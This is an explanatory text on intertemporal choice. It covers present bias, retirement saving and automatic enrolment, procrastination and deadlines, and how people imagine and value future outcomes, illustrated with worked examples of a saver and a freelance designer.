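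With these values, our saver's decision depends on whether she can withdraw the money. Suppose for simplicity that her satisfaction is proportional to her spending. If she puts the $300 into an account that she can't touch for 30 years, the $973 she will receive is worth 0.5 × 0.99³⁰ × 973, or about $360, to her today, so she saves. If she can withdraw the money at any time and expects to spend it next month, saving it is worth only about $150 to her today, so she spends the $300 now. She can therefore build up savings in a locked retirement account while carrying a credit card balance.

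A β of 0.5 is far below the 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work in Augenblick and colleagues' experiments. The estimates are hard to compare because the "present" differs in length. It lasted a day in the food example, but the simulated households make decisions once a year. The lifecycle estimate also depends on the assumption that households choose their retirement savings. If employers or the government do much of that saving for them, their retirement wealth is weaker evidence of patience.

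### Automatic enrolment

Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k), which employees fund through deductions from their pay. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up unless they object. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that switched to automatic enrolment. Participation was 86% among employees hired after the switch, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before. Most of the new participants also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, which few earlier employees had chosen.

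The return, the tax rules and the employer's contribution were the same for both groups. If most employees had carefully compared spending now with spending in retirement, changing what happened when they did nothing should have made little difference. It made a large difference, so a careful comparison probably did not determine many employees' contributions.

Some people who keep the default may still have weighed the choice. Suppose signing up takes effort that our saver would pay $100 to avoid, and each month of delay costs her $30 in employer contributions. If her β is 0.5, the effort counts for $100 today but only $50 if she waits until next month, while the lost $30 counts for $15. She puts it off because 50 + 15 is less than 100. Next month she will face the same choice and may put it off again, even though she knows joining would be worthwhile. Others may take the default as their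 employer's advice, or be so unsure of the right amount that they see no reason to change the default.

Automatic enrolment raises long-run saving much less than it raises participation. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine 401(k) plans and estimated that it increases long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, which would be $18 of each $3,000 paycheck for our saver. Automatically raising the contribution over time would add another 0.3%, or $9. The effects are small partly because people often change jobs and withdraw much of their balance when they leave. Also, only 40% accepted the first automatic increase.

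Some extra saving comes with extra borrowing. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues studied the introduction of automatic enrolment at small British employers. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension savings, but also £7 to debts such as personal loans and overdrafts.

Employees seem to respond to their circumstances, but often not until after they have joined the plan. Someone who never considered her pension contribution may still notice that she is short of money each month, or that she could use her old pension to pay for a move between jobs. Her employer's default may determine how much of her pay she saves this month, but it doesn't determine whether the money will still be there in 30 years.

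### Low saving without impatience

A person may also save little because she has better or more urgent uses for the money. If our saver owes $300 on a credit card that charges 20% a year, paying it off saves her $60 in interest over the next year, while the retirement account would earn $12. If she has no cash for emergencies and little room to borrow, $300 in the bank may be worth more to her than $973 at 65. If she is young and expects a much higher salary later, saving now would move money from years when she has less to years when she expects to have more. Waiting to save then makes sense even if she cares equally about every year of her life.

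Tannira and Bettencourt show how strong this effect can be for someone who can barely cover the essentials. Suppose she needs $2,500 of her $3,000 for rent, food and other essentials, and her satisfaction is proportional to the logarithm of what she spends above that amount. With a discount rate of 2%, she would need a return of 14% a year to plan for her total spending to grow by 2% a year. If she had no essentials to pay for, she would need only 4%. A researcher who left out the essentials would conclude that she was very impatient, although her discount rate is only 2%.

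This is consistent with Carvalho and colleagues' experiment, in which people divided money differently before payday but did not schedule work differently. In *Scarcity and Intertemporal Choice*, Sharma, Tully and Wang (2022) analysed survey answers from 2,354 Americans and ran five further studies. They found that the effect of feeling short of money depends on how soon people need it. When people felt they lacked money for something they needed soon, they chose smaller-sooner rewards more often. When the need was further away, such as a future wedding or college tuition, this effect was weaker and sometimes reversed.

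Sharma and colleagues found that people's choices depended at least partly on which payment would be more useful for the need they had in mind. People have a reason to take money now if they are worried about next week's rent, but to wait if they are worried about tuition in ten years. If feeling poor simply made people short-sighted, it should have pushed them toward the earlier payment whatever they needed the money for.

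Pressing needs can't explain all low saving, however. When a company starts enrolling employees automatically, their rents and debts don't change, yet many more of them save. Among people earning between $100,001 and $250,000 in Rick and colleagues' survey, 48% of spendthrifts carried credit card debt, compared with 16% of tightwads. *The Role of Behavioral Economics and Behavioral Decision Making*, a review of research on Americans' retirement saving, also finds that people often fail to save as they intend. An unexpected bill could explain one missed monthly savings target. If someone earns enough to meet her target but misses it month after month, researchers have better reason to suspect present bias, neglect of the alternatives or a decision she never got around to making.

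## What must a person work out to decide whether to prepare for a meeting?

Suppose it is Tuesday evening, and a freelance designer will meet a potential client on Thursday evening. She thinks she has a 50% chance of winning the contract and that an hour of preparation would raise it to 65%. Preparing, like saving for retirement, would mean giving up something now for something later, but she has to look only two days ahead.

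In a delay-discounting task, both options are usually sums of money. Here, the sooner reward is relief from effort, an hour on the sofa instead of at her desk. The later reward is a better chance of winning the contract. If she prepared for 100 meetings like this one, the preparation would change the result of about 15. She would win about 50 of the others and lose about 35 whether or not she prepared.

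The designer can also decide more than once. If she turns on the television at seven, she can still start work at eight, or on Wednesday, whereas a laboratory participant who takes $20 today gives up the $30 for good. Because the designer can keep putting off the work until the meeting begins, she may end up unprepared without ever having decided not to prepare.

### What an hour of preparation is worth

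The hour is worth spending if

D × 0.15 × V > c,

where V is what winning the contract is worth to her, c is the cost of the hour, and D is the weight she gives to something two days away. Suppose that V is $400 and that she would pay up to $50 to avoid the hour's work. If she values a chance at its average payoff, the extra 15 percentage points are worth 0.15 × $400, or $60, so she should prepare.

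The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Value of the better odds | Cost of preparing | Does she prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60.00 | $50 | Yes |
| Her discount rate halves value in a year | $59.77 | $50 | Yes |
| She has a present bias (β) of 0.9 | $54.00 | $50 | Yes |
| She thinks the hour adds 10 points | $40.00 | $50 | No |
| She thinks the hour adds nothing | $0 | $50 | No |
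| She thinks she needs an hour and a half | $60.00 | $75 | No |

Even a steep discount rate, one that halves value in a year, removes only about 0.4% over two days. A present bias (β) of 0.9 removes 10%, and if her guess of 15 points is wrong, the gain could be zero. Without present bias, she should prepare if she expects to gain more than 12.5 points. With a β of 0.9, the threshold rises to 13.9, so the bias changes her decision only if her estimate falls between those two figures.

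Her discount rate matters more if the benefits of winning come long after the meeting. If the client won't pay until a year later, the same rate halves the value of her better odds of winning, from $60 to $30, and she shouldn't prepare.

She can learn little about the 15 points from experience, because she never sees how a meeting would have gone if she had prepared differently. Even if she decided by coin toss whether to prepare, she would need about 170 meetings with preparation and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. She also needs a separate estimate for each further hour. If a second hour would raise her chances only from 65% to 72%, it would be worth $28, and she should stop after the first.

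### Putting it off until tomorrow

Suppose she could prepare equally well on Tuesday or Wednesday evening. The result arrives on Thursday either way, so how much she discounts it affects whether she prepares but not which evening she chooses. On Tuesday, with a β of 0.9, an hour of work costs her $50 if she does it that evening but seems to cost only $45 if she leaves it until Wednesday, so she puts it off. On Wednesday, the better odds are worth $54 to her and the hour costs $50, so she does the work.

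With a β of 0.8, she never prepares. On Tuesday, she plans to do it on Wednesday, because she values the better odds at $48 and counts an hour's work the next day as only $40. On Wednesday, the same hour counts as the full $50, which is more than $48, so she gives up. She meant to follow her plan, but she had assumed that she would feel the same way a day later.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares "naive" people, who make this mistake, with "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own present bias. In the paper's example, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week. Her β is ½, and she does not otherwise discount the future.

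| Saturday | Value of the film she would miss | How costly waiting one more week seems that day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 13 | She can't wait any longer |

Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. A naive person always thinks she will write it the following week, and ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated person knows that she would put the report off again on the third Saturday. So on the second, she compares missing a film worth 5 now with missing one worth 13 in two weeks, which she discounts to 6.5, and writes the report. Because she expects to do this, she sees the first film.

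Even a weak present bias can be expensive for a naive person, because she may put the work off many times. Suppose a compulsory job costs $50 today, and the cost rises by 10% each day she delays. With a β of 0.9, doing the job tomorrow always looks slightly cheaper than doing it today, so she keeps putting it off, and after ten days it costs about $130.

Foresight doesn't always help. If the designer has a β of 0.8 and knows on Tuesday that she won't prepare on Wednesday, she still won't prepare on Tuesday, because the hour costs $50 and the better odds are worth only 0.8 × $60, or $48, to her. But on Monday, when both the work and the meeting are still in the future, preparing seems to be worth 0.8 × ($60 − $50), or $8, so she would pay up to $8 for a way to force herself to prepare.

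People seem to foresee only a little of their present bias. *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) cites a study by Augenblick and Rabin in which participants anticipated only 10% to 24% of it. Foresight may not make people act sooner, however. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* (Cerrone and Lades, 2017), participants did a task on one of three dates. Those classified as sophisticated, meaning aware of their present bias, did it significantly later than those classified as naive, the opposite of what O'Donoghue and Rabin's model predicts. The model may be wrong, or the study's new measure may have misclassified some people.

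A more ambitious plan can also cause delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Choice and Procrastination*, show that a person who is only partly aware of her self-control problem may pass up a good option, intending to complete a better one, and then never complete it. Our designer might skip an hour of making notes because she plans to build a full sample website for the client, and then arrive with neither. For the same reason, people may procrastinate more on important goals than on unimportant ones.

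Waiting can also be sensible. Suppose the designer has no present bias, and an hour's work on Wednesday is equally likely to cost her $30 if the day is quiet or $60 if it is busy. Preparing on Tuesday would gain her $10. If she waits, she can prepare only if Wednesday is quiet, for a gain of $30, and skip it otherwise, so waiting is worth $15 on average. Waiting is the better plan, even though an observer would see her put off the work and perhaps never do it.

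### Forgetting, misjudging and disliking the work

She might also intend to prepare on Wednesday and forget. If the hour is worth the same to her on both evenings and she has no present bias, even a small risk of forgetting is enough reason to prepare on Tuesday. With a β of 0.9, she values preparing on Tuesday at $54 − $50, or $4, and preparing on Wednesday at $9 if she remembers, so she will wait unless she thinks she is more than 56% likely to forget. Present bias makes her willing to take a large risk of forgetting, and if she overrates her memory, she will take a larger risk than she realizes.

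People may also remember a task but forget how hard it is. In an online experiment reported in *People may put off work after forgetting how demanding it will be* (Salvador, 2026), people received unwelcome information about a task. Those who were not reminded of this information were more likely to expect the task to be easier later, and this optimism was linked to doing less of the work early.

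People often underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. If the designer sets aside an hour on Wednesday night and needs two, she will arrive half prepared even though she kept to her plan. If she overestimates the time, she may not start.

Bisin and Hyndman's experiment shows how overconfident people can be about finishing a task. In it, 278 students could earn money by alphabetizing lists of words. One group had a week to sort a single list for $20, while the others had two weeks to sort up to three lists for $15 each. Most lists had 150 words and took less than an hour, but the software rejected any list with a mistake without showing where the mistake was.

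Students with three lists put their chance of finishing all of them at 83% to 90% on average, but no more than 38% in any group finished the third. Students with one list put their chance of finishing at about 86% to 91%, and 46% to 57% did. According to Bisin and Hyndman, the students seem to have underestimated how often they would make mistakes and overestimated how long they would persist. About 62% of those who failed on their first attempt never tried again.

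Some people put off a task mainly because they dislike it. *Frontostriatal Functional Connectivity Underlies the Association between Punishment Sensitivity and Procrastination* describes a theory in which people delay when the immediate unpleasantness of a task outweighs the discounted value of its outcome. This can happen even when a person discounts little. If the designer hates preparing so much that she would pay $70 to avoid the hour, she should skip it even if she cares about Thursday as much as about today.

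Or she may doubt, perhaps correctly, that preparation helps much. If she thinks clients decide mostly on price, she may expect the hour to add only 5 points, which would be worth $20.

All these people would be on the sofa on Tuesday evening, so a researcher can't tell from their inaction which of them is impatient. The researcher would learn more by changing one thing at a time. A reminder should help someone who forgets but not someone who thinks preparation is useless, while evidence that the client reads proposals carefully should help the second person but not the first. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question how much people underestimate their own procrastination because they don't foresee their present bias, and how much because they misjudge the effort or overrate their memory.

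### Do people who discount steeply procrastinate more?

In Bartels and colleagues' survey, patience in a discounting task had a correlation of only 0.02 with starting tasks early, but people described their own habits. Two smaller studies recorded when people did a required task.

Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, measured separately how much people discount rewards and effort. In the main experiment, 43 adults made hypothetical choices between less of something sooner and more of it later. The items included rewards such as sushi and efforts such as sit-ups. Participants then took home ten administrative forms, such as a passport renewal, and had 30 days to fill them in and email copies. They believed they would be paid for the study as soon as they finished the forms, but only if they met the deadline.

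Among the 37 who returned the forms, those who discounted effort more steeply took longer to do so (a correlation of 0.35). To these people, a given amount of work seems much less burdensome if they can do it later. Reward discounting was almost uncorrelated with the delay (−0.07). In the laboratory, effort discounting also predicted how often participants chose to do a task tomorrow instead of today, but reward discounting did not.

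Le Bouc and Pessiglione also compared two accounts of how people chose a day for the forms. In one, a person picks the best date at the start and keeps to it. In the other, she compares today with all the remaining days, and repeats the comparison daily. The second account fitted the data better, although its predictions correlated at only 0.29 with the actual delays. It assumed that everyone reconsidered the forms once a day, but many participants probably forgot about them for a while.

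Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, did find a link between procrastination and the discounting of money. They studied 84 psychology students at New York University who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester. University records showed when students did each session. Two weeks after the semester, the students made 51 choices between a smaller amount of money immediately and $25 to $35 later, with a chance that one of their choices would be paid out.

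Zhang and Ma calculated the average day on which each student completed a half-hour of the work. The average ranged from day 19 to day 101 and was later for students who discounted money more steeply.

| Measure of procrastination | People | Correlation with discounting of rewards or money | Correlation with discounting of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days taken to return the forms | 37 | −0.07 | 0.35 |
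| Average day of research sessions | 84 | 0.28 | Not measured |
| Day the research requirement was complete | 84 | 0.21 | Not measured |
| Questionnaire about academic procrastination | 84 | 0.21 | Not measured |

Only the 0.35 and the 0.28 are statistically significant. Zhang and Ma suggest that the average day is a more sensitive measure than the completion day, but the gap between 0.28 and 0.21 could be due to chance. The true value behind the 0.28 could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Even at 0.28, discounting accounts for only 8% of the variation in when students did the work.

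Both studies also left out people who never finished, who may have been the worst procrastinators. Le Bouc and Pessiglione excluded the six participants who never returned the forms. Zhang and Ma excluded 21 students who did less than seven hours, some of whom had chosen to write papers instead. They also excluded 80 who did more than they had to.

The two results for money and other rewards may differ because of when the reward arrived. Participants with forms to fill in expected to be paid sooner if they finished sooner, so those who discounted steeply had a reason to hurry. The students received their course credit at the end of the semester no matter when they did the work. A study of 37 people could also easily miss a true correlation of 0.2.

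The designer is in the same position as the students, because the meeting is on Thursday no matter when she prepares. If she is choosing between two evenings, her choice depends on how much easier the work seems when it is a day away, which a task about money doesn't measure. The experiments in *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* isolated this effect by paying participants a month later whatever they chose. Delaying mental work made it more acceptable only when the work was demanding, so people may put off preparing a difficult presentation but not checking the time of the meeting.

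### Deadlines

Since a sophisticated person might pay to force herself to work, researchers have tested whether people set themselves deadlines and whether the deadlines help. The best-known evidence that they help is in Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). In one study, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three documents, each containing 100 errors. According to the paper, people with weekly deadlines corrected 136 errors on average, and people who could hand everything in on the last day corrected 71. People who set their own deadlines fell in between.

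Hyndman and Bisin (2026), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated this study with new participants and found that deadlines had a negligible effect. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, then examined a file of the original data. In the last-day group, 18 of the 20 participants had corrected exactly the same number of errors as another participant in each of the three documents. People in the original data who did well on one document were hardly more likely to do well on the next, whereas the correlations in the replication were between 0.74 and 0.90. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up.

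*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* reached a similar conclusion about the paper's other main study. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory. Wertenbroch, who said he had never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper, and it did so in September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

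Bisin and Hyndman's word-sorting experiment is better evidence. Some students could set binding deadlines for themselves, and many did, but the deadlines didn't help them finish. With a single list, 31% set one. With three lists, between 33% and 62% set one for the first list, depending on the time of the semester and the length of the lists.

| Students with three lists | Share of lists completed |
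|---|---|
| Only a final deadline | 47.0% |
| Evenly spaced deadlines set by the researchers | 40.6% |
| Free to set their own deadlines | 36.8% |

The difference between the first and last groups is statistically significant. With a single list, students who could set a deadline finished more often than those who couldn't (57% compared with 46%), but this difference could be due to chance.

Deadlines can backfire because they leave less time to recover from a mistake. Students who started within a few hours of a deadline had less than a 50% chance of finishing, compared with at least 70% for those who started a week or more ahead. Some of this gap may exist because more careful students start earlier. The deadlines were strict, so a student who missed one lost the payment for that list, whereas a designer who tells herself to finish by Tuesday can still work on Wednesday.

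Regular deadlines also did not help with a longer task. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks. Requiring a set number of hours each week neither reduced procrastination nor raised the share who finished.

A shorter deadline did help in an experiment by Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy, which Berman (2016) describes. More than 30% of people used a bakery gift certificate when it was valid for two weeks, compared with fewer than 10% when it was valid for two months. Many who didn't use theirs agreed that they had kept thinking they could use it later. Present bias alone doesn't easily explain this, because present-biased people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model do pleasant things too soon. People may have put off the trip to the bakery because it was a nuisance, but they may also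 have forgotten the certificate or expected more free time later. A designer with a month to prepare for her meeting could make the same mistakes, even if she looked forward to the work.

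## How do people construct a value for an outcome that nobody has priced?

Before the freelance designer can decide whether to prepare for her meeting, she needs some idea of how good winning the contract would be. Researchers call this kind of internal estimate, which a person uses to decide, a value signal.

In a delay-discounting task, the researcher does part of the valuation by stating each reward as an amount of money. A participant knows at once that $30 in a week is better than $20 in a week, and she can use the amount as a starting point. To work out what the money is worth to her, she still has to judge how much the week matters and what the money would do for her. But she can choose without answering either question, by comparing only the two amounts and the two dates.

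Nobody tells the designer what winning is worth. The client may pay $400, but winning could also bring a useful reference, three weeks of dull work or a second contract in the spring. She has to think of these consequences, judge how good or bad each would be, and combine those judgments. If the second contract doesn't occur to her, she will value winning less, although nothing about the client has changed.

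Many researchers therefore think that people often construct their preferences when they choose, rather than recall them. If the designer had a stored value for each option, her choice shouldn't depend on which option she considered first or how clearly she pictured each one. Experiments suggest that both can matter, although most of the evidence comes from choices between stated sums, where people have the least to construct.

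### The order in which reasons come to mind

According to query theory, people value their options by asking themselves questions, such as why they should have something now and why they should wait. They usually start with the option they already expect to get. Recalling reasons for that option makes reasons for the alternative harder to recall, so they find fewer of them.

Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, tested this with a gift certificate that people could delay or receive early. In the first experiment, participants listed their thoughts while deciding. Which reasons they thought of first depended on whether they were considering a delay or a speed-up, and those reasons tended to outnumber the others. People who listed more reasons to have the certificate now also discounted more.

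These people might have decided first and then listed thoughts that justified their decision. In a second experiment, Weber and colleagues therefore told participants which reasons to list first. When participants followed the order that people use spontaneously, they discounted more when considering a delay than when considering a speed-up, as usual. When they listed the reasons in the opposite order, the difference disappeared. The results of a third experiment, which used an indirect memory test, supported the idea that the first reasons interfere with recalling the others.

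Query theory could explain why people wanted more money to wait a year for a video recorder than they would pay to get it a year early. People who expected to get the recorder right away would think first about the pleasure of having it now.

Reeck, Figner and colleagues (2021), in *Framing the Future First*, made a similar comparison with 20 people in a brain scanner. Participants were due to get one of two gift certificates, such as $58.90 today or $72.90 in two weeks, and could switch to the other. They saw each pair both ways, starting with the sooner certificate or with the later one. Overall, the starting certificate made no clear difference. Starting with the later one made people more patient only when the sooner one was available that day.

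The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, was more active when participants started with the sooner certificate. Reeck and colleagues suggest that they were picturing the sooner certificate more vividly. But a scan doesn't show what someone is picturing, so the experiment in which Weber and colleagues reversed the order of reasons is better evidence for query theory.

If the theory also holds for decisions without stated amounts, the designer's choice could depend on what she expected to do on Tuesday evening. She would think first of reasons to rest if she came home planning to rest, and of reasons to prepare if she had set the evening aside for work.

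### Abstract and concrete outcomes

Even if our saver thinks about retirement before the $300 coat, she might find few reasons to save. According to construal theory, people construe, or interpret, distant events more abstractly than near ones. The saver can picture the coat in detail, but she may think of retirement only as "being comfortable". If a vague outcome attracts her less than a concrete one, she may buy the coat even though she cares as much about her life at 65 as about her life today.

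*The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* describes a brain-imaging study by Mitchell and colleagues in which participants imagined enjoyable events happening now or in the future. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, was less active when they imagined future events. A week later, the participants whose activity had fallen least chose delayed rewards more often in a discounting task. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that people imagine future rewards less fully and that this makes them less patient.

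The result has another possible explanation, because activity in the same area also rises with how much a person values a reward. Participants may have imagined the future events just as fully but found them less appealing. The scan would then have measured their impatience rather than its cause.

In *Beyond impulse control*, a review of brain research on choices between sooner and later rewards, Kapetaniou and Soutschek (2025) cite evidence that brain activity associated with vividness weakens as a reward's delay grows. They suggest that people should become more patient if the sooner reward becomes less concrete or the later one more concrete. Adding "and $0 later" to the sooner option may make the sooner reward less concrete. To make the later reward more concrete, researchers usually ask people to imagine an event happening around the time they would receive it.

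### Imagining a particular event

Episodic future thinking is imagining a specific event in one's own future. A person who knows she will be 65 in 30 years is thinking episodically only if she pictures something happening to her then, such as eating breakfast in a particular kitchen.

In 2010, Jan Peters and Christian Büchel asked people to choose between sooner and later payments. Some of the later payments appeared with a short description of an event the participant had planned for around the same date, so a payment in 45 days might appear next to the words "holiday in Paris". People chose the later payment more often when they saw these cues, and the effect was stronger for events they imagined more vividly.

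The events in such experiments were usually pleasant, so the cues might work by putting people in a good mood about the later date. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The Value of Emotion* with three groups of about 30 Chinese students. Each student first made 96 choices between money today and more money in a week, two weeks or a month. They then made similar choices while imagining events such as a birthday party (positive), failing an exam (negative) or washing clothes (neutral). A computer picked one choice at random, and the student received that payment.

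| Events the students imagined | Chose the sooner payment without imagining | Chose it while imagining |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 49% | 39% |
| Negative | 48% | 57% |
| Neutral | 48% | 48% |

Practice or boredom can't easily explain these changes, because the neutral group made just as many choices in the same order and didn't change. The effect of picturing an event at the later date depended on whether the event was pleasant, since picturing a neutral one had no effect.

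In *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking*, Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues (2019) analysed choices that 55 people made without cues and then, three days later, with positive, neutral and negative cues drawn from their own lives. All three kinds of cue lowered the discount rate, k. The logarithm of k fell by 0.26 with positive events, 0.21 with neutral ones and 0.10 with negative ones. Calluso and colleagues concluded that concreteness and pleasantness each make people more patient.

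Their evidence for concreteness is weaker. The session without cues always came first, and no group repeated the task without cues three days later, so familiarity with the task could explain some of the fall. The differences between the three kinds of cue are more reliable because participants saw the cues in varying orders. These differences match Liu and colleagues' finding that pleasant events raise patience most.

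Other studies have produced conflicting results. According to Calluso and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues obtained the same results in 2018 as Liu and colleagues had, but Lin and Epstein found that neutral events also reduced discounting. In 2019, Bulley and colleagues found that positive and negative events both made people more patient than neutral imagery did.

It is also unclear why imagining a birthday party should change the value of a payment. Liu and colleagues told their students that the events had nothing to do with the choices. Picturing a party doesn't tell a student what she could buy with 30 yuan next month, but it may make next month seem more attractive. The saver could learn more from imagining her future. If she pictures a typical month at 65 in detail, she may notice that she will still be paying rent, which is a good reason to value the $973 more.

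However, imagining an outcome more accurately would not always make people more willing to wait for it. If the designer pictures the client's project in detail and realises how tedious it would be, she has a good reason to value the contract less.

Age may also limit the effect of cues. In an experiment in *Features of Imagination that Contribute to Value-based Decision Making* (Juarez, 2022), younger adults chose later payments more often when they saw a cue for an event they had rehearsed, but older adults did not. The cues increased activity in similar brain regions in both groups. Two further studies by Juarez found no conclusive difference between people who imagined past successes and those who imagined past failures.

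### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

A person can also undervalue later outcomes because she predicts them badly. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, compare her to a driver who sees a pothole ahead, thinks it is small and discovers too late that it is large. The driver doesn't brake, but we wouldn't conclude that she cares less about damage to her car because it is a few seconds away.

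In their model, a perfectly patient person imagines how good an outcome will be, which gives her a signal of its value that is right on average but noisy. The signal is noisier for more distant outcomes. Because she knows her imagination is unreliable, she combines the signal with her prior, which is the value she would expect from outcomes of this type before thinking about any particular one.

Suppose she can take either a weekend away now, which would be worth 60 units of satisfaction to her, or a longer trip in ten months, which would be worth 100. Before she thinks about a particular holiday, she expects it to be no better than staying at home, which is worth 0. Holidays vary around this expectation with a standard deviation of 50, or a variance of 2,500. She imagines a holiday today without any noise, but the variance of the noise rises by 250 with each month of delay.

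At ten months, the variance of the noise is also 2,500. The best estimate gives her imagined value a weight of

2,500 / (2,500 + 2,500) = ½

and gives her prior the other half. On average, she imagines the trip correctly as worth 100, so her average estimate is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0, or 50. The weekend is immediate, so she values it correctly at 60 and usually chooses it. An observer would say that she discounts the trip by half, although she cares about all months equally.

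If both holidays are 20 months further away, the weights become a third (2,500/7,500) for the weekend and a quarter (2,500/10,000) for the trip.

| When the holidays would be | Average estimate for the weekend (true value 60) | Average estimate for the trip (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend now, trip in 10 months | 60 | 50 |
| Weekend in 20 months, trip in 30 months | 20 | 25 |

She now tends to prefer the trip, so her preference will probably reverse as the weekend approaches. In general, the weight is 1/(1 + αt), where t is the delay in months and α is the monthly increase in the noise variance divided by the variance of her prior. Here α is 250/2,500, or 0.1. This is the hyperbolic discount function, with α in place of k.

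The result depends on her prior. If she expected the average holiday to be worth 100, her average estimate for the trip would be 100 at any delay, and she would wait for it. If she expected 80 and the trip was worth only 40, she would overvalue it at 60 from ten months away. Poor foresight pulls all her estimates toward her prior, so it looks like impatience only when the later outcome is better than she expected. Gabaix and Laibson consider this the usual case because real outcomes tend to be more extreme than people expect.

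Gabaix and Laibson also distinguish poor foresight from present bias. Unlike someone who knows she is present-biased, a person with poor foresight has no reason to commit herself in advance, because she will know more about both holidays when the time comes. Poor foresight alone therefore can't explain why many participants in Augenblick and colleagues' work experiment chose to commit themselves. Gabaix and Laibson say that it exists alongside present bias and ordinary discounting.

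If Gabaix and Laibson are right, people should discount less when they know more about the type of outcome or have more time to think. They cite research by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task. The same monkeys hardly discounted at all when they faced choices with similar timing in a task modelled on foraging. They may have seemed impatient in the first task because they didn't understand it.

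Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, add that people can reduce the noise by thinking harder, which takes effort. It makes sense to spend more effort when more is at stake. In their model, the best discount rate to have is

k = 1/(β|r|),

where |r| is the size of the reward and β measures how strongly a person's mental effort responds to it. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.) Doubling the reward halves k. If someone has a k of 0.1 per day for $100, then $100 in ten days is worth half its face value to her, while $200 in ten days is worth two thirds. The model thereby produces the magnitude effect.

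Gershman and Bhui checked the model against earlier data from 1,382 people, some of whom had to justify their choices in writing. Those who gave reasons discounted less, particularly when the sums were small. This is consistent with people already thinking carefully about large sums and being able to think harder about small ones when prompted. The model also fitted 1,284 people's answers to 27 choices better than several versions of hyperbolic discounting did.

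In a new experiment with 221 people, however, the best-fitting model was hyperbolic discounting in which the discount rate and the consistency of choices varied with the amount. The experiment did confirm one specific prediction, that the size of the reward would have less effect on how consistently people chose when the rewards on offer varied more.

Both papers leave it unclear what people have to imagine when the reward is a stated sum. In Enke, Graeber and Oprea's mirror task, people made nearly the same pattern of errors with money that was paid at once, so the errors may come from the calculation rather than from picturing the future. Noisy simulation seems to describe the designer's problem more naturally, since she doesn't know what the contract would be like, but Gershman and Bhui tested the idea only with money.

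### Choosing between payments without imagining the future

If people have to imagine the future to value a later payment, those who can't imagine it should do badly in a delay-discounting task. Researchers have tested this with people with amnesia after damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions. These patients often have trouble imagining new events as well as remembering old ones.

*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes H.M., a patient with severe amnesia. When a researcher asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied, "whatever is beneficial". Other researchers asked patients with hippocampal damage to imagine lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Healthy people described the scene in detail, but according to *From memory to prospection*, some of the patients could imagine only the sky.

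In 2012, Donna Kwan, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues gave people with amnesia a delay-discounting task. The patients' discounting was not abnormally steep, and later studies have repeatedly found the same. According to York University's account of the study, these patients make much better decisions about the future when they don't have to construct a narrative.

People may discount losses less steeply than gains because they dread a loss while they wait for it. The psychologists Adam Bulley and Daniel Schacter proposed that people need episodic future thinking to take this dread into account. If so, people with amnesia should discount gains and losses more alike than other people do. Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) tested this prediction in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*.

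Six people with amnesia and 14 healthy people chose between gaining up to $100 now and gaining $100 after a delay of between one day and five years. In a separate session, they chose between losing money now and losing $100 later. The immediate loss could be as large as $150, in case they preferred losing more now to waiting. Both groups discounted losses less than gains, by about the same amount.

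Patt and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on general knowledge about themselves. A person may know that she hates having an unpaid bill without picturing the day she has to pay it. With only six patients, though, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, so imagination might still contribute moderately.

These results make it unlikely that the standard task requires episodic future thinking. A participant can choose the $30 because she knows she will have expenses next week, or because an extra $10 seems a lot for a week's wait. Healthy people might still imagine the future when they choose, even if they don't need to. The cueing experiments show that imagining the future can change their choices, but they don't show that people normally do this.

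Researchers have also given the cues to people with amnesia, with conflicting results. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, compare two such studies. In their own, participants imagined made-up events, such as spending $54 at a bar a month from now. Healthy people became more patient, especially if they described the events in detail, but the patients did not. The patients described specific events, but with very little detail.

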